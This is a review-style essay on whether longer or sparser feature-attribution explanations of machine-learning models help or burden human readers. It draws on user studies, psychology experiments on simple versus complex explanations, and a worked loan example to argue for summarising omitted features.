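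The fall in recognition from 71.7% to 56.8% is also uncertain, because the standard deviations were 25 to 29 points. If these describe differences between participants, and the groups had about 31 people each, the gap between 8 and 32 concepts is a little over two standard errors, and the gap between 16 and 32 could easily be due to chance. The additional misses did not make predictions less accurate, perhaps because many of the extra concepts had too little weight to change which scene scored highest.

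These results don't show that performance collapses at 32 concepts. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and no group worked with more than 32. The limit of 32 depends heavily on another part of the study, in which participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model and chose the one they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, with 33%, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64.

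Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts because people recognised fewer concepts in longer lists and few of them wanted more than 32. One participant who preferred 16 wrote that 32 "is a lot". But the preferences also reflect the options offered. There was no option between 32 and 64, and longer explanations matched the model more often. Someone who chose 32 may have found it tiring but worth the extra correctness.

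Later researchers have sometimes simplified this result. Panousis and Marcos cite the study as evidence that users prefer "a handful of concepts per explanation", although most participants chose at least 16.

### More bars in the chart

Only one of these experiments varied the number of important features in an explanation, which is what a threshold count measures. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people bar charts of the most important features in models that predicted Airbnb prices. Each person saw ten pairs of charts, each pair with a different odd number of features from 1 to 19, and had to pick the model that would be more accurate on new listings. One group saw attributions from SHAP, two groups saw the weights of simple linear models, and a control group saw random numbers.

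Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. But the task was so hard that a longer chart could have done little to reduce accuracy. People who saw random numbers chose correctly 54.8% of the time. Those who saw SHAP attributions chose correctly 61.6% of the time, and the two groups with linear models did no better than the control group. The charts also showed an error figure for each model, and the researchers suspect that people who had no other basis for choosing picked the model with the lower error.

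The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06 in log-odds, apparently for each additional feature. If someone had a 50% chance of choosing correctly with one feature, their chance with 19 features could be anywhere from 37% to 75%. The experiment found no clear effect of length on this task, but it doesn't rule one out. It also didn't measure reading time, so the longer charts may still have taken more effort.

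Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, studied how people change their own features to get a better result from an algorithm, as an applicant might to qualify for a loan. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, and both errors grew when the model had more features.

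Errors in judging the features' weights also grew when the weights were less equal, a difference that a count of features doesn't measure. In the mathematical model that Ebrahimi and colleagues use for such errors, a feature with 70% of the weight might seem to have 55%, and a feature with the other 30% would then seem to have 45%. An applicant with this bias would spend too much effort on the minor feature, even if she read the list quickly and remembered every item on it.

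Several recent experiments have changed the detail or layout of explanations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of parts. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared several levels of explanation for breast cancer decisions, from none to very detailed. The most detailed level increased mental demand, while concise and visually clear explanations showed the most promise for reducing it. The most detailed level was also more complex, so length alone may not explain the increase.

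Layout can matter even for a very short text. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices. Participants took longer to choose a recommendation when it came with an explanation, but an unstructured explanation added more than twice as much time as a structured one that was also always visible. They rated the structured version as less demanding to read. Their ratings of how demanding it was to understand the recommendation or decide what to do did not differ significantly, so the benefit was apparently limited to reading.

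A better test of the threshold count would show people the same attribution cut to different lengths and measure their time, errors and ratings on a task they can do. It could borrow a procedure from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which collects predictions of a model's answer to a changed question, first without an explanation and then with one. The improvement between the two predictions measures how much the explanation helped. Repeating this with one, two, four and eight features could show which additional features help people and which only take up their time.

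### Results by outcome

The table lists the experiments that varied the number of parts. An outcome in the last column may still have changed by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What changed | What did not clearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | Rules, new concepts, repetitions | Time rose. Ratings fell with more rules. With drugs, accuracy fell with more rules and rose with more concepts. | Accuracy with food |
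| Lage and colleagues | Rules, new concepts, repetitions | Time and rated difficulty rose with more rules and concepts. | Accuracy |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Two or eight features, with weights visible or hidden | People predicted the model best with two visible weights and worst with eight. Visible weights made mistakes harder to correct in three of four experiments. | How closely people followed the model with two visible weights, compared with eight hidden ones |
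| Slack and colleagues | Operations needed to run the model | Time rose. Accuracy fell for decision trees. | Accuracy within the other two types of model |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 8, 16 or 32 concepts | Time rose. People recognised a smaller proportion of the concepts. | Accuracy of the resulting predictions |
| Dinu and colleagues | 1 to 19 features in a bar chart | – | Choice of the more accurate model |
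| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Number of features, equality of weights | People misjudged importance more with more features or less equal weights. | – |

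## Can reading effort be predicted from the explanation alone?

A designer can test an explanation on readers to learn how much effort it takes, but it would be easier to calculate this from the explanation itself. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues made the most direct attempt at this in *COGAM* (2020). They counted the parts of a chart, then measured how much time each kind of part adds. Other researchers have checked whether existing scores, such as entropy and the Gini index, match people's ratings.

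### Visual chunks

The charts in COGAM explain models that predict house prices by adding up one contribution per feature. The most detailed version, a generalized additive model, gives every feature a line graph showing how its contribution changes with the feature's value. A sparse linear model keeps fewer features and gives each a single weight, drawn as a bar. COGAM mixes the two by dropping the least informative features, turning the straightest curves into bars and smoothing the others. The charts describe the whole model, so a bar shows a feature's weight, not its attribution for one house.

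Abdul and colleagues call their units visual chunks. Earlier studies of graph reading had found that people take longer over a line that changes direction more often, apparently because they take in each continuous trend as one piece. A curve therefore has one more chunk than it has turning points. For example, a curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and three chunks. Straight-line graphs and bars get weights of their own, because people may read them differently:

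load = curve segments + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

As with the threshold count, features that are left out add nothing.

### From chunks to reading time

To find the weights, Abdul and colleagues showed 305 online workers one chart each, drawn from 27 designs. Each chart had 4, 8 or 12 features. Anywhere from none to all of the features were shown as curves, and the rest as either bars or straight-line graphs. Participants knew that the chart would disappear before the questions began, and the researchers recorded how long each person studied it. A regression on the logarithm of that time gave the following weights.

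| Addition to the chart | Rise in log reading time | Rise in reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One curve segment | 0.039 | 4% |
| One straight-line graph | 0.071 | 7% |
| One bar | 0.048 | 5% |
| One typical curve (3.4 segments) | 0.133 | 14% |

The percentages assume natural logarithms because the paper gives only "log", with no base. The weights apply to the logarithm of reading time, so their effects on reading time multiply. Going from four bars to eight multiplies the reading time by e^(4 × 0.048), or 1.21, an increase of 21%. If the logarithm is to base 10, the increase is 56%.

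If a chart with four bars takes a minute, one with eight takes 73 seconds and one with twelve takes 88, so each extra bar adds slightly more time than the one before. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the opposite when people checked lists of concepts, with the time per concept falling as the lists got longer. The tasks were different, but applying the COGAM formula to charts with many more than 12 features would be unwise.

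The weights also show why a feature count can't predict reading time unless the format is known. By this formula, eight typical curves take nearly twice as long to read as eight bars, though both show eight features.

### Two problems with the weights

Abdul and colleagues convert the results into α = 1.83 and β = 0.686. The value of α compares a straight-line graph with a curve segment, as the load formula requires (0.071/0.039 is 1.82). The value of β roughly matches the ratio of a bar to a straight-line graph (0.048/0.071 is 0.68), but the formula requires the ratio of a bar to a curve segment (0.048/0.039 is 1.23). Their conclusion that bars are quicker to read than straight-line graphs holds either way. But putting the printed β into the formula gives twelve bars a load of 8.2 curve segments, while the regression implies 14.8.

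A deeper problem is that the weight for curve segments was negative in the original regression, which had separate terms for the number of curves (0.385) and the total number of segments (−0.073). Among charts with the same number of curves, then, people spent *less* time on those with more segments. Abdul and colleagues got a positive weight by combining the two terms, using the average of 0.293 curves per segment in their charts.

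They suggest that people process several segments as a batch. It is also possible that the regression couldn't separate the two effects, because charts with more curves nearly always had more segments. Either way, the calibration supports removing a curve or replacing it with a bar, but it gives no evidence that smoothing a curve saves the reader any time, even though smoothing is one of the main ways COGAM is supposed to reduce load.

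### How much the formula leaves unexplained

The regression had an R² of 0.34, so it explained about a third of the variation in log reading time. Compared with guessing the same value for everyone, it reduced the typical error by only about 19%. Even this overstates how well the chart alone predicts reading time, because the regression also included each participant's age and how accurately they later recalled the chart, neither of which a designer would know in advance.

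Much of the remaining variation probably comes from differences between people, such as how carefully they work or how used they are to graphs. A formula that predicts individuals badly can still be useful to a designer who only needs to know which of two charts will take longer on average. But with about 11 people per design, the averages are rough, and the paper doesn't report how well the formula fits them.

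The participants also had to score at least 80% on a chart-reading test, which only 23% of the 1,318 people who attempted the survey passed. This made the timings more reliable, since someone who can't read a line graph may give up early or stare at it for minutes. But it means the weights describe people who are good with charts. Abdul and colleagues conclude from the low pass rate that most lay users couldn't use such explanations effectively.

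Participants also had to memorise the chart, so the seconds per bar include time spent memorising as well as reading. Someone who can look back at the chart, such as a loan applicant who received it in a letter, may need less time for each additional bar.

### A test of the prediction

In their main study, Abdul and colleagues used the calibrated formula to choose a COGAM chart, aiming for about the same predicted load as a sparse linear model and about the same accuracy as the full additive model. They then compared all three, showing each participant one explanation. Most people again failed the screening. Of 1,858 people, 398 passed, and the reported group sizes add up to 381.

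| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter for the sparse linear model and COGAM than for the full additive model |
| Recall of the chart | Better for the sparse linear model and COGAM |
| Matching features to unlabelled charts | No significant difference (average of 3.16 out of 4) |
| Self-rated mental effort | No significant difference (average of 5.77 out of 7) |
| Errors on what-if questions | Largest for the sparse linear model, smaller for COGAM, smallest for the full additive model |

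The reading times matched the formula's predictions. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the study used the same housing data, kind of participants and memorising task as the calibration. The study also found no significant difference in reading time between COGAM and the sparse linear model, but this doesn't prove that they take equally long to read.

The researchers would have found no effect if they had relied on the ratings of mental effort. They suspect that everyone found the task demanding, which left little room for the ratings to differ, and that people who had seen only one chart had nothing to compare it with.

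Participants could see the chart again when they answered the what-if questions, which asked how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another. On a line graph, the reader can find both values on the curve and compare their heights, but a bar requires multiplying the change by a weight. One participant complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math". A short reading time can therefore mean that the reader still has some of the work to do. The paper contradicts itself on which explanation people found easiest to understand. One test ranks the full additive model last, but the summary describes the sparse linear model as the hardest.

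### Sparsity scores and ratings of images

COGAM's weights come from people's reading times. Most complexity scores aren't calibrated this way, and researchers have only recently begun to compare them with human judgements on a large scale.

For images, *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of ratings called PASTA. Twenty-four trained annotators rated explanations from 20 methods on a five-point scale, with five people rating each explanation. One of the six questions was whether the explanation was easy to understand. For heat maps, the correlation between the answers and the Gini index was −0.08, so more concentrated maps got very slightly worse ratings. The correlation is statistically significant because there are so many ratings, but the index accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

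The heat maps' stability predicted ease of understanding better, though still weakly. Kazmierczak and colleagues added random noise to the images and measured how much each heat map changed. Maps that changed more tended to be slightly harder to understand (correlations between −0.16 and −0.19), perhaps because unstable maps look messier.

They also trained a neural network to predict the ratings from a picture of the explanation, and tested it on images and methods it hadn't seen. Its best rank correlation with the majority rating was 0.25 for ease of understanding, compared with 0.50 for whether the explanation matched the annotator's own reasons. Individual annotators' ratings for ease of understanding correlated at 0.72 with the majority, though that figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own rating apparently counted toward the majority. Still, people seem to agree fairly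 well on which heat maps are easy to understand, and neither the Gini index nor the network predicts those shared judgments well.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) shows one way such scores can go wrong. It tested explanations of satellite images, where the thing to be recognised may cover most of the picture. If a forest fills the whole image, a correct heat map should highlight nearly all of it. Entropy and the Gini index will both score this map as complex, though the viewer has only one thing to take in. Both metrics will give a better score to a map that highlights a small patch, even if the patch is no easier to interpret.

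### Counting changes in a table

A count should work better for tables of named features than for pixels. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, using explanations that list changes that would have led to a different prediction. Their sparsity score is the number of features changed, much like SEV−. They asked 167 people to rate 85 explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and averaged the five ratings into one quality score.

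Across all 85 explanations, the correlation between the number of changes and the quality score was smaller than 0.1 in either direction. The three datasets gave different results:

- **Mushrooms, edible or poisonous:** the number of changes and three related scores had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with ratings such as satisfaction and detail.
- **Levels of obesity:** most correlations were positive. The strongest were for other scores, including how much of the SHAP importance the changed features covered.
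- **Heart disease:** the correlations were all weak, with no consistent direction.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer changes in the mushroom dataset and fuller explanations in the obesity dataset. However, their rating scale ran from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, both preferences would be the other way round, but they would still differ between the datasets.

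They also tried to predict the ratings from seven computed scores, in all 127 possible combinations. Most of the models predicted ratings of new explanations less accurately than guessing the average rating. In the paper's main example, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best model explained 33% of the variation, but picking the best of 127 models makes a lucky result likely.

With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more, so it could have missed a moderate link between the number of changes and the ratings within any one dataset. The researchers argue that a score with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use.

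### Fraud analysts and eight kinds of Shapley value

The newest evidence on feature attributions comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The task was close to their normal work. For each case, participants saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and a few written reasons. They decided whether the case was risky, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

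The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, all shown in the same layout. The versions differ in what they substitute for a feature the method has not yet revealed. They measured sparsity as the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. A lower ratio means a sparser explanation. The ratio is the square root of the Hill number of order 2, so it is 1.98 for attribution A, 1.63 for B and 2.00 for C.

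In the table, a sparsity rank of 1 would mean that a version was always the sparsest. Review times and the odds of higher confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and the odds of a "clear" rating are relative to the average explanation.

| Replacement for an unrevealed feature | Average sparsity rank | Median review time | Odds of "clear" | Odds of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
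| Values from cases with a chosen model output | 2.15 | × 1.04 | × 0.68 | × 1.30 |
| Zero | 3.97 | × 1.16 | × 0.57 | × 1.20 |
| The average value | 4.39 | × 1.03 | × 1.17 | × 1.49 |
| Values taken together from real cases | 4.40 | × 1.01 | × 1.18 | × 1.11 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 4.98 | × 1.06 | × 1.52 | × 1.20 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 5.17 | × 1.00 | × 1.25 | × 1.55 |
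| Any value in the range, equally likely | 5.25 | × 1.11 | × 0.79 | × 1.02 |
| Values that fit the revealed features | 5.68 | × 1.05 | × 1.23 | × 1.58 |

The two sparsest versions were among the three that participants found least clear. Review time didn't follow sparsity either. The second sparsest and second least sparse versions slowed people down most, and the sparsest had almost no effect.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared individual reviews, adjusting for case difficulty and participant experience. None of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, because no version reliably made decisions more accurate, and more confidence without more accuracy can lead people to trust a model too much.

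This study varied more than sparsity, because changing what replaces an unrevealed feature also changes which features rank highest and whether they raise or lower the risk. An analyst may have found a sparse explanation confusing because it omitted something she expected or emphasized something irrelevant. The results therefore don't show that shortening a given attribution makes it less clear, but they do show that a sparsity score is a poor guide for choosing between attribution methods, which is one of its most common uses.

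### Where size does predict difficulty

The size of an expression can predict its complexity ratings very well when everything else stays the same. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) compared the structure of mathematical expressions with how complex people rated them. The number of operators, such as plus signs, accounted for 80% of the variation in the ratings, and the number of variables and constants accounted for 66%. A formula that combined total size, depth of nesting, and the number and size of the distinct blocks correlated with the ratings at 0.96.

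That is far better than any result for heat maps or attributions, though the comparison isn't quite fair. The analysis apparently used one average rating for each of 25 expressions, and averaging removes the differences between people that made up much of the variation in COGAM's reading times. The researchers also fitted the combined formula to the same ratings they used to judge it. A more basic reason for the better result is that all the expressions used the same notation, so hard ones differed from easy ones mainly in length and depth of nesting. Attributions from different methods also differ in how plausible and tidy they are, and people respond to those differences as well.

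Even if the score correlated highly with people's ratings, it might not predict effort. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data by asking people to predict a model's output. The participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. People may call an explanation clear because it looks familiar or agrees with what they already believe.

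One way to avoid this is to fit the formula to people's answers instead of their opinions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did so for 1,000 computer-generated formulas. Each respondent to an online survey answered eight questions, such as which graph matched a formula or whether its value could be negative. The researchers used the answers to learn a formula that estimates how interpretable other formulas are.

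## When does a longer explanation serve the reader better?

Explanations with more parts usually take longer to read, but some people want them, and some tasks need information that a short explanation leaves out. People may like an explanation that doesn't help them, so preference and usefulness need separate evidence.

### One cause or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with two symptoms. Treda could have one disease that causes both symptoms, or two other diseases that each cause one. When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the more satisfying explanation.

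This could simply be a judgement about probability. If all the diseases are equally rare, an alien is less likely to have two of them than one. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided version, 50 had the disease that explained both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If aliens catch diseases independently, the chances are

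one disease: 50/750 = 0.07

two diseases: (610/750) × (620/750) = 0.67

The two-disease explanation is ten times as likely, but 7 of the 18 students who saw these numbers chose the single disease. Across all eight versions, students responded as if they had multiplied the odds of the simpler explanation by about four. For example, when the odds were two to one against the single disease, multiplying by four makes them two to one in favour, and 12 of 18 students chose it.

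Most of the students could do the multiplication when asked to in a separate question, so they apparently didn't think to do it for Treda. In a version where the odds were three to two in favour of two diseases, 61% chose the single disease. When Lombrozo also stated that about 73 aliens had both of the others, only 17% chose it. Much of the preference for simplicity therefore seems to come from people not combining the numbers themselves. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes a similar pattern in experiments with 2,820 people, whose preference for simple causes often shrank or reversed once they had statistics about those causes.

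A simple explanation can also distort how people remember the evidence. Lombrozo showed 108 students the aliens screen by screen instead of giving them totals, and later asked how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the odds were two to one against it, students who had still chosen it estimated 19% on average, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8%.

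### When people want more reasons

Other experiments found the opposite preference, for explanations that give more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues that used real questions, such as why China's population hadn't fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer mentioned exemptions for ethnic minorities and rural families, and another mentioned longer lives and wealthier couples who could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that combined the two.

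The two experiments offered different kinds of choice. Choosing Treda's two diseases meant rejecting the single disease. The reasons in the combined answer about China could all be true together, and the shorter answers left some of them out. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, which tested 544 adults, confirms that the preference for simplicity depends on causal structure. The preference was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and reversed in a third arrangement.

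A feature attribution is more like the answer about China. All ten contributions in the loan example are parts of one explanation of one prediction, so a list of three is a shortened version of it, not a rival explanation. Lombrozo's result is therefore weak evidence that people want fewer features.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that people use simplicity and complexity to judge different things. They start from the standard rule for comparing two explanations:

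odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence under the first explanation / probability of the evidence under the second)

Suppose a plane crashes, either because its landing system failed or because its wings and engine both failed. If the three failures are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the landing system explanation starts out 1,000 times as likely as the other. Now suppose witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine. If a crash with smoke has a probability of only 1 in 10,000 when the landing system fails, but is certain when the wings and engine fail, the odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10. The more complex explanation is now ten times as likely as the simpler one because it accounts for the smoke.

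Johnson and colleagues found that people make both kinds of judgement even without numbers. Participants thought that a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease than two, but that an elf with two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. When they had to pick an explanation, they favoured the simple one. On a scale from −5 (simple) to 5 (complex), the average was −3.8 when diseases always caused their symptoms and between −2.5 and −3.0 when they only sometimes did. This preference was weakest for social events with uncertain causes, at −1.2. Its strength varied with the subject, but these experiments found no overall preference for complexity.

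Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They asked 523 people to rate explanations that earlier participants had written for events such as a university's successful year. For each extra point of complexity on a ten-point scale, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points if the description of the event had included three details, and by 0.24 if it had included one. The more complex explanations gave one or two causes, just as the simpler ones did, but used more words for each.

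Adding a sentence about why a missing credit history raises the risk would make an explanation longer without adding a feature to the count. Zemla (2023) reports five experiments in which people cared less about having few causes when an explanation described how the causes worked. Readers who want a longer explanation may therefore sometimes want more detail about each reason.

None of these experiments shows that people understood the explanations they preferred. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* notes that perceived expertise also affected how people rated explanations in the 2017 study, and a long answer may just sound more expert. However, *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) found in three studies that people rated an explanation more highly when it supported the inferences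 their current task required.

### Three features or six

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) tested preferences for explanations of automated decisions. Participants chose between two explanations at a time, one with three features and the other with six. The explanations also differed in format and in how specific the features were, and the researchers used a statistical model to separate these effects.

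In the first study, 216 people chose between explanations for targeted advertisements and for refused loans, and preferred those with six features in both cases. Under the usual formula for such choices, the estimates imply that an average participant would pick six features over three about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans, if the explanations were otherwise alike. The second study asked 960 people about approved or refused bank loans for a laptop or a house. They also preferred six features, except for refused laptop loans, where the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps someone who can't get a small loan mainly wants to know the biggest obstacle.

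These results are evidence against the idea that people always prefer explanations with fewer features, but they don't show at what length people stop preferring longer ones, because no explanation had more than six features. Participants were choosing on behalf of a fictional customer, and Ramon and colleagues didn't measure understanding. For refused loans, participants had no clear preference between lists of the features behind the refusal and lists that also included features in the applicant's favour. The longer list would tell the applicant that her steady job helped, which she might need to know even if she wouldn't have asked.

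### What the missing features add up to

At a 5% threshold, attribution B has one significant feature. The other nine each fall below the threshold, but together they carry 40% of the total and can decide the outcome.

Suppose B explains another applicant's estimate, and the absolute contributions add up to 30 percentage points. Her missing credit history adds 18 points to the average borrower's 20%, bringing the estimate to 38%. The bank refuses anyone above 40%, so the only significant feature isn't enough by itself to explain a refusal. The other nine features each move the estimate by 1.33 points, and their combined effect depends on their signs.

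| Direction of the nine small features | Combined effect | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raise the risk | +12 points | 50% | Refused |
| Five raise it and four lower it | +1.3 points | 39.3% | Approved |
| All lower the risk | −12 points | 26% | Approved |

In every row, the threshold count is one and the significant feature is the same, so a reader who sees only "no credit history: +18 points" can't tell which row applies.

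The share of the total that a list leaves out is hard to predict from the threshold. If *m* features fall below a threshold of *t*, their combined share can be anything up to *m* × *t*. With nine features and a 5% threshold, the limit is 45%. With 20 or more, the limit reaches 100%, so the threshold no longer guarantees that the list includes anything important. A coverage rule controls the omission directly, since a list with 95% coverage leaves out at most 5% of the total, but for B this requires listing nine features.

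Dropping features can also be harmless, as in attribution A. The five features below the threshold have contributions of −1.5, +1, +0.5, −0.5 and 0 points, which add up to −0.5. Leaving them out changes the applicant's estimate from 51% to 51.5%.

Readers may not know how to interpret what an explanation leaves out. *Inside Ockham's Razor* tests the idea that people treat an explanation as neutral about causes it doesn't mention, so that "Treda has this disease" leaves open whether she has others. If people read attributions the same way, they won't assume that the missing credit history was the bank's only reason. But they still won't know whether the omitted reasons amount to half a point or 12 points.

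### Matching the explanation to the task

How much an omission matters depends on the reader's task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank's model. A refused applicant may want only the most influential factors, while an employee checking that the model ignores gender and race needs every factor, however small.

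Nofshin and colleagues built four kinds of attribution to test such differences. The *faithful* kind matched the model as closely as possible, the *sparse* kind set some attributions to zero, the *robust* kind stayed the same for similar inputs, and the last kind was both sparse and robust. The researchers first tried these on simulated readers, which were small decision trees trained on ten examples, and then on 156 people, who read about aliens, studied ten solved examples and answered 30 questions.

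| Task | Best kind for the simulated readers | Result for all human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Decide whether a change would raise or lower a risk score | Robust | Robust beat sparse, but not clearly faithful |
| Predict a diagnosis | Faithful and sparse, about equally | No clear difference between faithful and sparse |
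| Predict a diagnosis under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

The clearest result is from the forbidden-trait task. The model often depended on the forbidden trait only slightly, with an attribution of about 0.05, and sparse explanations could leave out this small effect. One participant with a sparse explanation noticed that it "seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples" ("glow" was the forbidden trait).

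The same thing could happen with the loan table. The number of dependants has a share of only 0.01, so it isn't among the five significant features. If the bank weren't allowed to use it, a list of those five would wrongly suggest that the bank had complied. No threshold based on importance is safe for checking compliance, since a rule against using a feature applies however little the feature contributes.

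For questions about changes, stability mattered more than detail. The model's output followed a general trend with small ups and downs. A faithful explanation described the slope at one point, which might be part of a small dip, while a robust explanation described the trend. Some participants with robust explanations also did well by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore. Simplifying can also hurt performance on these questions, as in the COGAM study, where people made the largest errors on what-if questions with the sparse linear model.

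The evidence that people need sparse explanations when they are short of time is weaker than the paper suggests. Its text reports that sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure, but its table shows no significant difference across all participants. The advantage apparently appeared only in the better-performing half of each group, about five of roughly ten people. Selecting people by their scores also makes the comparison less reliable.

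Nofshin and colleagues also designed the models so that the four kinds of explanation would differ, and they favoured test questions on which the simulated readers had shown the expected effect. These choices make the study better evidence that the right explanation can depend on the task than evidence of how much it usually does. If a model used only one feature, for example, its sparse and faithful explanations would be identical.

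### Confidence without better judgement

A longer explanation could also make people trust a prediction more than they should. Nofshin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations made people rely too much on an AI system and perform worse as a result. This finding is about explanations in general and doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The experiments relevant to length are less clear. In the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, participants who saw less sparse explanations were more confident but did not make better decisions. This would be consistent with over-reliance, though the explanations also differed in ways other than sparsity. In the apartment experiments, the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the model's mistakes.

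Short explanations carry a similar risk. Students in Lombrozo's study who chose a single, unlikely disease as their explanation came to overestimate how common it was. An applicant who reads one convincing reason for a refusal might likewise stop looking for errors in the other reasons.

A direct test would have to include wrong predictions. Researchers could show people the same wrong prediction with no explanation, with its top two features, and with all ten, and record how often they accept it. If acceptance rose with length while accuracy on correct predictions stayed the same, the extra features would be adding only confidence. Asking people whether they like the longer version can't reveal this, because they may like it partly for the misplaced confidence it gives them.

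### Shortening the list without hiding the rest

The simplest remedy is to add one line for everything below the threshold. For the applicant in the first row of the table above, the explanation would be:

- No credit history: +18 points
- Nine smaller factors together: +12 points

The reader now has two items instead of ten, and they add up to the full difference from the average borrower. Lombrozo's study indirectly supports giving people the total. The students in it rarely multiplied the numbers unprompted, but most accepted the two-disease explanation once they knew how many aliens had both diseases. Readers of an attribution probably won't add up nine small contributions either, and a printed total means they don't have to.

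The total can mislead when contributions have opposite signs. If five of the nine factors raise the risk and four lower it, "+1.3 points" makes them look unimportant, although their effects add up to 12 points when signs are ignored. Showing "+6.7 and −5.3 points" avoids this and takes barely more space. Neither version would help the employee checking for a forbidden feature, because it could be any of the nine.

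Grouping works better when the small features have something in common. If all nine describe the applicant's existing debts, "existing debts: +12 points" is more informative than "nine smaller factors", and she can act on it. But the label has to be one that readers want. Ramon and colleagues compared specific features, such as a particular website, with general ones, such as "fashion". People preferred general features in explanations of advertisements and specific ones in explanations of loans. Each general feature replaced exactly one specific feature, so the study tested how a group is worded, not whether a shorter list helps. The result still suggests that a loan applicant would want to see which debts counted against her.

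Another option is to show the main reasons first and let readers open the full list. This suits a bank whose explanations serve several kinds of reader, because an applicant can stop after two lines and an auditor can continue. But it helps only if people know when to look further. Someone who sees one reason and a button marked "more" can't judge whether the hidden part is worth reading. A button marked "nine smaller factors: +12 points" shows that the refusal depended on them.

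Hiding details in a list that readers must open could also slow down those who need them, much as looking up separate definitions did in the alien-feeding experiments. The first view should therefore contain whatever the usual reader's task requires. For a compliance check, that could be a single line stating whether the forbidden feature affected the prediction. This would be shorter than any list of significant features, but producing it requires looking at every feature, including those with the smallest attributions.
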